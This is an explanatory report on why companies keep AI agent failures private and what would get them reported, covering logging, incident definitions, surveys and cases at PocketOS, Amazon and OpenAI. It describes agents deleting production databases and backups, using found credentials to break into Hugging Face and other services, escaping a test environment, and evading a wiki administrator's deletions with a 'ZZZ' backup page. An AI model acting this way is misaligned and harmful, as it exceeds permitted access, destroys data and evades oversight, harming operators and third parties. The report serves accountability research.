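# Why Companies Keep AI Agent Failures Private, and What Would Get Them Reported

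## Agent misbehavior, and who could report it

An AI agent is software built on a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal with little step-by-step instruction. It can take actions such as running code, sending mail or moving money. For example, a chatbot can draft a refund letter for an employee to send, while an agent with access to the payment system can issue the refund. In mid-2025, 62% of the 1,993 companies McKinsey surveyed were at least experimenting with agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) quotes this figure but warns that such estimates are prone to hype.

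Agents also do things nobody asked for, and the company that ran the agent usually keeps the record to itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that the failures that become public are mostly the dramatic ones, and that worries about reputation are likely to keep it that way. It also says that nobody collects the subtler failures that companies regularly find in-house. Other companies running the same product get no warning. Contracts, legal advice and gaps in disclosure law help keep the record private, though some older industries have found ways to get comparable failures reported.

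### Enterprise agents and their logs

Staufer and colleagues listed a product as an agent only if it could work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), act on its surroundings as well as converse, and handle vague instructions. Thirteen of the 30 products on their list are enterprise workflow agents, which are platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, where a company builds agents for its own business tasks. The company connects the agent to its systems, gives it credentials, and decides which tools it may use freely and which need a person's approval first.

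What anyone can later report depends on what the logs contain. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a complete activity log as a record of every input and output: the standing instructions, the user's prompt, any web pages or files the agent read, the model's written reasoning, and each tool call with its result. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, would add the identity the agent acted under, the chain of people and agents that delegated the task, and the difference between the autonomy the agent's designers allowed and what it actually had at the time.

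Commercial logs often record less. Microsoft's audit record for Copilot and related agents lists the user, the time, the agent's version, the model, and the files the agent read, created or modified. It includes only ID numbers for prompts and replies, and Microsoft directs customers who want the text to a separate search tool. Companies using Copilot Studio cannot stop activity data from being collected, but they can disable the audit logs and prevent message text from being retained. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, exports no events until an administrator sets up a destination for them. A system that Salesforce introduced in November 2025 goes further, logging user inputs, responses, reasoning steps, model calls and safety checks, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

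Claude Code, a coding agent, can export a log entry for every tool call, but Anthropic leaves out the text of prompts and commands unless the company using it turns on logging for them. After a failure, a default export would show that the agent ran a shell command successfully but not that the command deleted anything, so an investigator would have to find the session's transcript to learn more. Even the fullest export setting omits the model's extended reasoning.

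### Misbehavior, breaches, vulnerabilities, flaws and near misses

Much of the difficulty in getting agent failures reported comes from words that sound interchangeable and carry different legal duties.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent misbehavior | A significant action by an agent that its operator did not instruct and would not have allowed, with or without harm, with or without an attacker | An agent asked to move one meeting cancels a director's whole week |
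| Data breach | In most disclosure laws, unauthorized access to or acquisition of protected data; the exact wording varies and matters | A thief copies a clinic's patient list |
| Software vulnerability | A weakness that an attacker can exploit | A crafted email can make an assistant send out private files |
| Flaw | Any defect in an agent or its setup that makes misbehavior likelier, whether or not an attacker could use it | An agent's instructions do not distinguish the test database from the live one |
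| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | An agent issues a command to wipe a server, and a permission rule blocks it |

One event can fall under several of these terms, and a vulnerability can exist for years without causing any event. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers found it and told Microsoft, which fixed it, and nobody documented harm to a customer. The OECD, whose definitions many reporting schemes borrow, calls an event an AI incident only if harm followed, and a "hazard" if it could plausibly lead to an incident. Agent misbehavior covers both incidents and hazards, as long as the agent did something significant that its operator would have forbidden.

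The public record is uneven across these categories. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 487 public records of agent-related events disclosed since 2022. Of these, 285 are vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed or attacks that they demonstrated, and only five of the 285 involved real harm. Another 92 are failures that no attacker triggered, of which 87 led to real harm and five did not. Kumar and colleagues caution that their catalog cannot show how many events went undisclosed, but five harmless failures is very few for software in such wide use. Companies probably do not publish such failures, because a near miss causes no outage that they have to explain and harms no one who might complain.

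### Four test events

The four events below are invented. They differ in who is harmed, who could notice and which laws might apply, so they make a useful test for any contract, statute or reporting scheme.

1. The deletion. A coding agent, told to fix a configuration error, deletes a company's production database and its backups. No outsider is involved and no data leaves the company.
2. The refunds. A refund agent at an online shop pays 300 refunds against the shop's policy and logs them as approved by a person.
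3. The supplier login. A purchasing agent finds a password in an old file, uses it to enter a supplier's system and reads a price list. The list contains no personal data.
4. The misdirected mail. An agent mails customer records to the wrong client.

All four cases are agent misbehavior. The misdirected mail is also an ordinary data breach, which clerks also caused long before agents existed, and it serves as the comparison case. The other three fit existing categories less neatly, but all are plausible. Kumar and colleagues, for example, list a July 2025 case in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

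### What each party can see

Events like these can involve up to four parties. The developer trains the underlying model. The vendor sells the agent product and is sometimes also the developer, as Anthropic is for Claude Code. A software company that sells a refund agent running on Claude is only the vendor. The deployer runs the agent in its own business. A third party is anyone outside the contract whom the agent's action affects, such as the deployer's customers or the supplier with the price list. Nearly all the products in Staufer and colleagues' index depend on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so a fault in one model could appear at many deployers at once.

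The deployer usually sees the most of an agent's misbehavior. It can see that a database is missing or check the payment ledger, it knows what its policy was, and it can ask the employee whose name is on an approval. But it can still misread its own logs. Claude Code's log marks whether each permission came from a rule or from a person. When a user clicks "Yes, and don't ask again" in an ordinary interactive session, that choice is logged as the user's, and later automatic approvals are logged as coming from configuration. In sessions without a person at the keyboard, or sessions run through Anthropic's kit for building other agents, the later automatic approvals are also logged as the user's. With a refund agent built that way, a single click could produce 300 entries that look like human decisions. An investigator might not be able to tell from the log entry alone whether the agent wrote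 a false approval or the logging convention produced one.

The developer sees less, and its access is shrinking for some customers. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses from business software for up to 30 days, and approved customers can have that content excluded from retention. Anything an agent sends to an outside service falls under that service's retention policy, so records of one event may be held by several companies and deleted on different dates. Under its *Covered Models* policy, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its strongest models for at least 30 days. It is temporarily offering eligible customers zero retention while it phases in a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage.

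OpenAI and Anthropic have disagreed over how much customer data they need to keep. Axios, in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), quotes Anthropic predicting that its retention rule would be unpopular with customers and might lose it business. Anthropic considers the rule essential for detecting attacks that unfold over many requests. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes OpenAI's alternative, an automated monitor that checks related interactions together and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. The customer receives the full alert and decides whether to share more. One risk OpenAI mentions is an agent that continues to act after being told to stop. Under this arrangement, OpenAI could learn that something like this had happened at a customer but be unable to tell anyone what it was.

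Retaining records would not solve the problem by itself, because a developer with a complete record of the deletion might still not recognize it as misbehavior. A command to delete a database looks the same whether or not the owner wanted it deleted. However, a vendor whose platform stores session records can notice the same fault recurring across customers, which no single deployer can do.

Third parties see only the effects of an agent's actions. The supplier's system registers a login with a valid password. Staufer and colleagues found that most agents do not disclose to outsiders by default that they are AI, so the supplier would have little reason to suspect one. Customers who received improper refunds might notice only the money and have no reason to complain.

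### Four audiences for a report

"Reporting" an event can mean telling any of four audiences, each of which needs different information. The people affected need to know enough to protect themselves, such as by changing a password or watching an account. A regulator needs the company's name and enough evidence to judge whether it broke a rule. Other companies need to know which product was involved, what permissions it had, and what it did, but they usually don't need the company's name. The public, including journalists and researchers, needs enough information to judge whether the technology and the firms selling it deserve trust.

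News of an event can reach only one of these audiences. After the misdirected mail, the company might tell the affected customers that their records went to the wrong recipient without mentioning an agent, and other companies using the same product would learn nothing. The shop could warn its competitors about the refunds through a trade group without any regulator hearing of it. A filing with a regulator may stay confidential permanently. Ezell and colleagues worry about that outcome in particular, and want private investigations to be made publicly accountable, for example through partial release or periodic summaries of trends.

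Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues point out that these databases lack the activity logs and system details needed to explain an agent's behavior. Companies have this information, but each keeps its own records separately. A government can require companies to disclose it and combine their reports, but its staff may lack the expertise to analyze them.

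Even a deployer willing to notify the people affected may struggle to find them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes identifying and notifying everyone affected by an enterprise agent with broad tool access as a hard engineering and governance problem. In the supplier login case there is one obvious party to call, but an agent that has spent a month editing records across several connected systems may affect hundreds, and a log that omits the content of its actions will not help the deployer find them.

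### The legitimate case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to hold back some of what they know, most obviously customer privacy. Logs detailed enough to explain a failure contain whatever people typed and the files the agent opened, which in a hospital or a bank means health and financial records. Publishing the raw log of the misdirected mail would repeat the breach on a larger scale. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend redacted logs in the initial report, with fuller versions available to investigators on request.

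Trade secrets are also a fair concern. An agent's instructions can reveal how a company works, and the shop's refund thresholds would help its competitors and, even more, fraudsters. Pustozerova and colleagues raise a worse possibility, that an attacker might provoke an incident at a company with a duty to report just to make it disclose confidential information. Publishing only aggregate figures does not fully protect that information, because someone could file crafted reports and compare them with the published totals to work out details of a rival's incident.

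Unfixed security holes justify delay. If the supplier's password still works, anyone who reads about the supplier login learns of a possible way in. The supplier should hear at once, other companies perhaps a little later, and the public after someone has changed the password. Unlike the other three reasons, this one stops applying once the hole is fixed.

Publishing the logs could also expose employees. Microsoft's audit record identifies the user behind each interaction, and Anthropic's Cowork logs include the user's email address when the company uses the product directly through Anthropic. In the refunds case, an employee's name might be on 300 approvals they never saw. Publishing that name before anyone has worked out how the entries got there would be unjust, and colleagues who saw it happen would be slower to report the next failure.

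These arguments mostly support choosing what to tell each audience, and only rarely support telling nobody. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company should preserve from the information it should disclose, and a company can preserve a lot while disclosing little. Removing names is not always enough to hide a company's identity, since an unusual combination of industry, product and type of failure can reveal it. But the deletion's useful lesson for other companies is that an agent working on a configuration error had credentials that could destroy both the database and its backups. Sharing that lesson would not reveal customer data, a real trade secret, a vulnerability that an outsider could exploit, or an employee's identity.

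## How three agent failures became known: PocketOS, Amazon and OpenAI

A deletion much like the invented one happened at PocketOS in April 2026, and the company's founder published his account the next day. Amazon employees told a newspaper about a second failure. In the third, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion before OpenAI had worked out that its agents were responsible.

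### PocketOS: a founder goes public

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers depended on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the first full account in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into mismatched credentials, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to erase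 the backups too. The newest copy Crane could recover was three months old.

Crane was the first to know about the deletion, and within ten minutes he had publicly tagged Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. Cooper replied that such a deletion should not have been possible. By Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS also contacted lawyers. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data, and he published his account.

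He wrote that every founder and engineering leader needed to know what had happened. He was also in a dispute with two suppliers, blaming Cursor for advertising guardrails that had failed and Railway for letting software destroy data without confirmation. He complained that Cooper had not called him, and he asked reporters and other affected customers to get in touch. The post had more than 6.8 million views within the week, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

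Railway responded within days. Cooper stepped in on Sunday evening and restored the data within an hour from disaster backups, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. Railway's public reply, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirmed much of Crane's story without naming PocketOS. Abdelwahab agreed that the token had the widest access Railway offers, that the setup process hadn't made the narrower options obvious, and that the deletion had run immediately, although a deletion made in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway then added the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software, which protects all its customers.

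But Abdelwahab contradicted Crane on two points. Crane had written that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks or environments, while Abdelwahab described tokens limited to a single project or environment. Crane had also believed the backups were gone. Abdelwahab explained that Railway keeps separate copies offsite and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. The Deep Dive reported that three months of data were still missing, but Leib wrote that both Crane and Railway said the data had been restored, so a full recovery seems more likely. An angry customer's first account can get important facts wrong, and here publication gave the vendor a reason to correct them.

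Cursor and Anthropic had made no public statement when The Deep Dive published its article. Several headlines focused on the agent's "confession". Asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This account is weak evidence, less reliable than the record of the command, although Crane treated it as testimony. A language model asked to explain a past action will produce a plausible explanation, which may not match what led to the action.

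If Crane had not posted about it, the rental businesses would have known that their bookings had vanished but not that an agent had deleted them. Railway's system had accepted a valid token, as it would from any engineer's script. The public AI Incident Database has an entry on the case, but it consists of press coverage prompted by Crane's post.

Crane was also unusually free to talk, because he ran the company and could plausibly put most of the blame on two suppliers. An employee who had left the token in that file would have had neither advantage. Crane also listed earlier complaints about Cursor, including a December 2025 case in which an agent deleted files after its user had told it not to run anything. A member of Cursor's team had publicly acknowledged a critical bug in that case. These reports were already public, but a company choosing a coding agent would have had to search for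 them.

### Amazon: employees and a newspaper

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had a 13-hour outage in a system that customers use to track their costs. The public did not learn that an agent had been involved until February 2026, when the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to the system. Four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon had written an internal report on the outage but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

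A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two outages in recent months after engineers let an agent fix a problem without intervening, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Three employees said the earlier outage involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI coding assistant. According to the sources, Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them. In both cases the engineers had skipped the usual approval from a second person. Some staff also doubted that the tools were useful for most of their work, while Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week.

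Amazon gave the Financial Times a different explanation, calling both events "user error, not AI error". It said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer in the December case had broader permissions than expected. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. On February 20, after the story had led the technology news site Techmeme for seven hours, Amazon repeated the argument in a public rebuttal that GeekWire described as unusually pointed. Amazon attributed the outage to a misconfigured role, which it said could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. It stressed that the outage had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and had prompted no customer inquiries.

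These accounts are compatible on most of the facts. Tighter permissions would have stopped the deletion, as Amazon says, and the company has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. But the permissions explain only why the deletion was possible, not why Kiro chose it, and Amazon's rebuttal did not address that part of the report. An engineer with the same access might well have tried something less drastic. Another company deciding how much access to give an agent would want to know about both the permissions and the choice. If companies decide for themselves what counts as an AI incident, events they label as user error will not be counted.

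The two sides disagree more sharply about the earlier event. Amazon had told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error and that the second one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its rebuttal, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if something went wrong internally without reaching an AWS service, but people who read only the rebuttal would probably conclude that nothing had happened. The public learned of the earlier event only through the insiders. Gizmodo pointed out that it went unnoticed outside AWS because no customer-facing service was affected.

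A similar dispute followed in March, after the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* drew attention to Amazon's retail business. Amazon responded on March 11, according to Quinn's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026). Amazon wrote that none of the outages involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless described the cause as unrelated to AI. The incident would not count as agent misbehavior, since a person took the action. Amazon also noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. Reporters who rely on insiders can get details wrong, and outsiders cannot settle such disputes while the internal reports stay private.

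Amazon both used Kiro and sold it. It investigated the December outage and added safeguards, as a company should. But it also had a product to defend, and Kiro's outside customers could have used the same lesson two months earlier than they got it.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: the victim speaks first

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of these agents, and nobody had deployed them to do a company's work. Hugging Face was also a technology company and had its own security team. The supplier login is the most similar of the four test events to this break-in, because the agents used credentials they had found to enter someone else's system.

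Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report released with it. The September dates come from Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff see an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet without permission | One internal team |
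| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal server and reports a flaw to the software's maker, JFrog | OpenAI's security staff and JFrog |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security team, which detects and stops them |
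| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, without OpenAI's name |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models were responsible | The public |
| July 28 | OpenAI says the agents also used four accounts on four other services | The public, without the services' names |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public |
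| September 10–24 | OpenAI notifies four Australian government bodies about separate activity in June | The four bodies |
| September 28 | OpenAI publishes an account of the Australian cases | The public |
| September 30 | OpenAI says it had notified more than 100 organizations by September 26 | The public; the Washington Post reports it on October 1 |

Hugging Face blamed the intrusion on an autonomous agent system but could not identify the model behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it called again with some of the credentials its agents had taken. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the next day.

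Hugging Face might therefore have traced the agents to OpenAI without help, so staying silent would have been a large risk for OpenAI. Few victims could trace an attack this way. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, whereas the supplier in the invented case would see one login with a valid password. If the supplier never noticed it, the purchasing company could decide whether anyone else found out.

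OpenAI's early statements were accurate but incomplete. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The August report showed that the alert that led to this discovery came three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and that staff had seen earlier signs in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. According to Gravestein (2026), two OpenAI researchers had already said earlier in August at Black Hat, a security conference, that the agents began hacking internal systems during training, before the cybersecurity test that OpenAI had first described.

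The internal team's observation in May shows a reporting failure inside a single company. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Laws and contracts that govern what a company tells outsiders cannot help when the people who would report a problem have not heard about it.

### Who was told, and who was named

OpenAI did not name the four other services on July 28. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that one of them was Modal, a cloud platform for AI software (Quartz, 2026). Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, then confirmed to Reuters and Axios that an agent had broken into a Modal customer's software but not Modal's own platform (Axios, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*). OpenAI named Modal in its August report but called another affected service only "Organization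 1".

Withholding those names was defensible. OpenAI said it was contacting the services' owners directly, and an organization whose users had left credentials exposed might reasonably want to avoid publicity. But it also left outsiders with less to check OpenAI's account against. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's seven-bullet update and described strong pressure on OpenAI to say more. Even after the technical report came out, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still asked what OpenAI had left undisclosed.

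The later notices came from a much broader search. OpenAI is going back month by month through about 50 petabytes of records from training and testing, using some 7,000 specialized processors at a cost of over half a million dollars a day. Automated reviews narrow the results, and human investigators look at what remains. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported that the search came as AI companies faced growing scrutiny after several breaches by agents.

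OpenAI notifies an organization if a model bypassed the organization's security controls without permission or interfered with its services. In unclear cases, OpenAI says it leans toward sending a notice. The cases include agents using exposed credentials and posting unwanted material on websites, so a notice does not necessarily mean that an agent read private information or compromised a system. OpenAI notified more than 100 organizations under its own criteria. One month into the search, it had found no other compromise on the scale of the one at Hugging Face.

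Zahn names four Australian recipients: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, Services Australia, Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. One of the agents' tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI says the agents reached no individual patient, medical or crime records. The company found the June activity in mid-August but did not notify the agencies until September 10 to 24, roughly three months after it happened.

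They could be told only because the June records still existed. A business customer could not have run the same search in September if its provider deleted prompts and responses after 30 days and it kept no logs of its own. Even with the records, few deployers could afford a search like this.

Another OpenAI case took longer to emerge and involved less obvious harm. In June, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to store information and coordinate with each other. When the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup page starting with "ZZZ" so it would last longer. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI treated the wiki activity as misalignment, meaning behavior at odds with what its developers intended, but treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a traditional security incident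 because the intrusion affected the security of OpenAI and others.

Companies have established routines for announcing security incidents, but the wiki activity was agent misbehavior and did not fit them. OpenAI said in September that it was developing a framework for reporting misalignment in training, testing and deployment. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has limits and that existing US transparency laws would not cover events like these.

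### Whether OpenAI gained from disclosing

Disclosure arguably served OpenAI's interests, because an AI company that admits its model broke into another firm is also telling people how capable the model is. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI described state-of-the-art cyber capabilities and encouraged security teams to apply for a program that gives them access to its models. In August it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world and predicted that other companies' models would soon have comparable abilities. That prediction may well be correct, but it also makes the failure look less like OpenAI's own. In Australia, OpenAI offered credits from a $1 billion fund alongside its admission.

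Disclosure also earned OpenAI some goodwill. In the July statement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. The day before, OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The commentator Zvi wrote in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that the company had "virtuously disclosed" those problems. OpenAI may have had several motives, but the disclosure suggests that it will sometimes report a failure even when no victim has gone public first.

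Disclosure also had serious downsides for OpenAI. According to Gravestein, fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve all material related to the intrusion and wrote that it posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack had forced the company to pause model training. A company looking only for publicity could have found a less damaging way to get it. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so the possible benefits of disclosure seem to explain how OpenAI told the story better than why it did so.

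Most deployers would not get these benefits. A shop's admission that its agent paid 300 improper refunds would not promote anything the shop sells. It may attract fraudsters and make customers wonder what else the agent has done. AI developers' willingness to disclose failures is therefore poor evidence that ordinary companies will do the same.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

The PocketOS case became public through the company's founder, who wanted help and could blame his suppliers. The Amazon case came out because employees were willing to talk to a reporter, and the OpenAI case because Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its own systems and chose to announce it. None of the three first became public through a regulator or an incident-reporting scheme.

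Few agent failures have anyone in such a position. The invented deletion would stay inside the company unless an employee spoke up, and people outside might never question the refunds or the supplier login. The misdirected mail is the most likely to become known because the wrong client has the records, but that client could easily assume a careless clerk sent them.

Dramatic failures, such as the deletion of a database in nine seconds, also get more publicity. Coding agents may be overrepresented because programmers often discuss their tools in public. These cases therefore don't show that coding agents fail more often than refund agents, or that Cursor and Kiro are more dangerous than their competitors. A rise in press reports could reflect greater interest after the Hugging Face intrusion rather than more failures.

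OpenAI's search is a rare indication of how much can stay hidden. Once the company began looking systematically, it found more than 100 organizations that met its criteria for a notice, and only a handful of these cases were already public. The agents came from training and testing, so the number is of little use for estimating how often agents misbehave in ordinary business use. That estimate would require searching the records of the companies that run them.

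## Why companies stay silent: surveys, lawyers and vendor incentives

The public record of agent failures is short, yet most companies that answer surveys about AI agents say theirs have misbehaved. In a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), 65% said agents had acted outside their intended scope at their companies, according to *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, got a similar result in January 2026, when nearly two-thirds of the 418 IT and security professionals it surveyed reported a security incident involving agents in the past year, according to The Paypers. In September, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) covered a survey by the software company Dataiku, in which more than half of UK firms said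 a rogue agent had affected their business or their customers.

These are vendor surveys. Cequence Security commissioned the EMA survey, and Token Security commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance survey. Both companies sell security products. Dataiku sells a platform for building and managing AI systems. A sponsor that sells a solution benefits when the problem looks common, and it can influence the results by choosing the questions and the headline figure.

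The two figures of about 65% also measure different things. In EMA's survey, 29% of respondents reported a measurable impact on their organization and 35.6% had caught a near miss before it did material harm. Together these make about 65%, so near misses appear to account for more than half of the headline figure. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, everyone who reported an incident also reported some harm to the business. Of these respondents, 61% had data exposed, 43% had operations disrupted and 35% lost money. They probably didn't count near misses as incidents.

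The wording matters even more in a Harris Poll of 300 senior US executives for WitnessAI, another security vendor. According to WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026), the pollsters asked how many AI security or operational incidents each executive's company had investigated over the previous year, and about 86% answered one or more. But only 70% of the executives' companies were using or piloting agents, so some of those incidents must have involved other kinds of AI. An investigation can also find that nothing went wrong.

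### Why the public count cannot be subtracted from the surveys

Halamish and Tokarev (2026) used public reports instead in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for the data-security vendor Cyera. They collected 7,246 reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, the security press and practitioners' accounts. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the reports, then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases that mattered to businesses, and in 188 of them an agent had done damage with no attacker involved.

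Subtracting the number of public cases from survey figures can give a misleading estimate of how many incidents stay private. In the best-matched pair of figures, about 270 respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey said they had had an incident in the year before January 2026, while Halamish and Tokarev found 27 public cases from January to November 2025. This comparison would suggest that nine in ten incidents stayed private.

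That conclusion doesn't follow. The Cloud Security Alliance counted people whose company had at least one incident, and Halamish and Tokarev counted events. One respondent's company might have had 50 incidents, and two respondents might work for the same company. The survey's incidents may include attacks, which the count of 27 leaves out. The public cases include complaints that individual programmers posted on GitHub and robotaxis that stranded their passengers, which a survey of IT departments would miss. The 418 respondents also chose to answer a survey about agent security, so they are not a random sample of companies.

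The public count is also uncertain. Halamish and Tokarev's three main categories add up to 218 cases, possibly because some cases belong to more than one. They also report 65 deletions in their text but 69 in a chart. Kumar and colleagues, whose registry goes back to 2022, found only 92 failures that no attacker triggered. The two teams read much the same public sources, yet their counts differ by a factor of two. Halamish and Tokarev think they almost certainly undercounted failures that leave no trace.

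The surveys do support the more modest conclusion that nearly all near misses stay private, even if EMA's respondents exaggerated a great deal. About 72 of the 202 said they had caught at least one, whereas Kumar and colleagues' registry lists five harmless failures worldwide that involved no attacker. Only seven respondents said they most often first learned of such behavior from a customer or partner, so the company usually finds out before any outsider does and can decide whether to tell anyone.

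### A survey that asked about withholding

HiddenLayer (2026), a vendor of AI security products, released its latest annual survey in March. Of the 250 IT and security leaders surveyed, 53% admitted that they had withheld reports of a breach for fear of a backlash, and 85% supported mandatory disclosure of breaches.

The 53% figure is good evidence that withholding is common, but it may not be an accurate estimate of the rate. It concerns AI security breaches, and HiddenLayer linked only one in eight of those to agents, so a respondent thinking of the invented deletion or refunds might well have answered no. It also covers only one motive, so it may not include companies that kept quiet on a lawyer's advice. "Withheld" could mean breaking a disclosure law or merely not issuing a press release. The sample is also in some doubt, because the press release describes 250 respondents while the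 web page for HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) advertises research from more than 500 security professionals. The true share could be higher, since people are often reluctant to admit concealment even in a survey.

The 53% and the 85% answers are compatible, though HiddenLayer describes the gap between them as hypocrisy. A company that discloses a failure on its own looks worse than competitors that kept theirs quiet, but that disadvantage mostly disappears if every company has to disclose. Someone who has withheld a report could therefore sincerely want a rule that applied to everyone.

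### What companies did about cyberattacks

Cyberattacks offer better evidence, because researchers can sometimes establish when a company learned of an attack and who revealed it. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, studied 276 attacks on 156 publicly traded companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. In 47 cases an outsider discovered the attack after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. The researchers classed the other 86 attacks as immaterial.

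When a company disclosed an attack promptly, its shares fell by an average of 0.33% over three days and 0.72% over a month. When an outsider exposed an attack that the company had withheld, they fell by an average of 1.47% and 3.56%. Amir and colleagues conclude that companies disclose the milder attacks and hide the more severe ones. An index of severity, based on the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach, also rated the withheld attacks as more severe.

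This probably overstates how severe the typical hidden attack is. Hidden attacks enter the data only after someone finds them, and outsiders are more likely to find large ones, such as the theft of 40 million customers' card details from the retailer Target. Small attacks that companies hid successfully are missing. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that part of the fall in share price may also be a penalty for the concealment. But these limitations do not easily explain why dozens of companies stayed silent about attacks that investors cared about once they heard.

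Amir and colleagues also estimated how suspicious investors must be before managers will disclose. If investors knew that a company had bad news, they would assume the worst from its silence, and it would do better to disclose. A company can benefit from silence when investors cannot tell whether it is hiding an attack or has not had one. They then mark down its shares only by the probability of a hidden attack multiplied by the average damage from hidden attacks. A manager gains from disclosing only if the actual damage is smaller than that markdown.

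The estimate takes the 3.56% fall as the average damage from a hidden attack and assumes that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and a cutoff above which companies keep quiet. The average disclosed loss is 0.72%, so the cutoff is twice that, or 1.44%, which is about 40% of 3.56%. This means managers disclose when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that an attack has happened. Even if disclosed losses aren't spread evenly, the cutoff must be at least 0.72%, which gives a minimum of about 20%.

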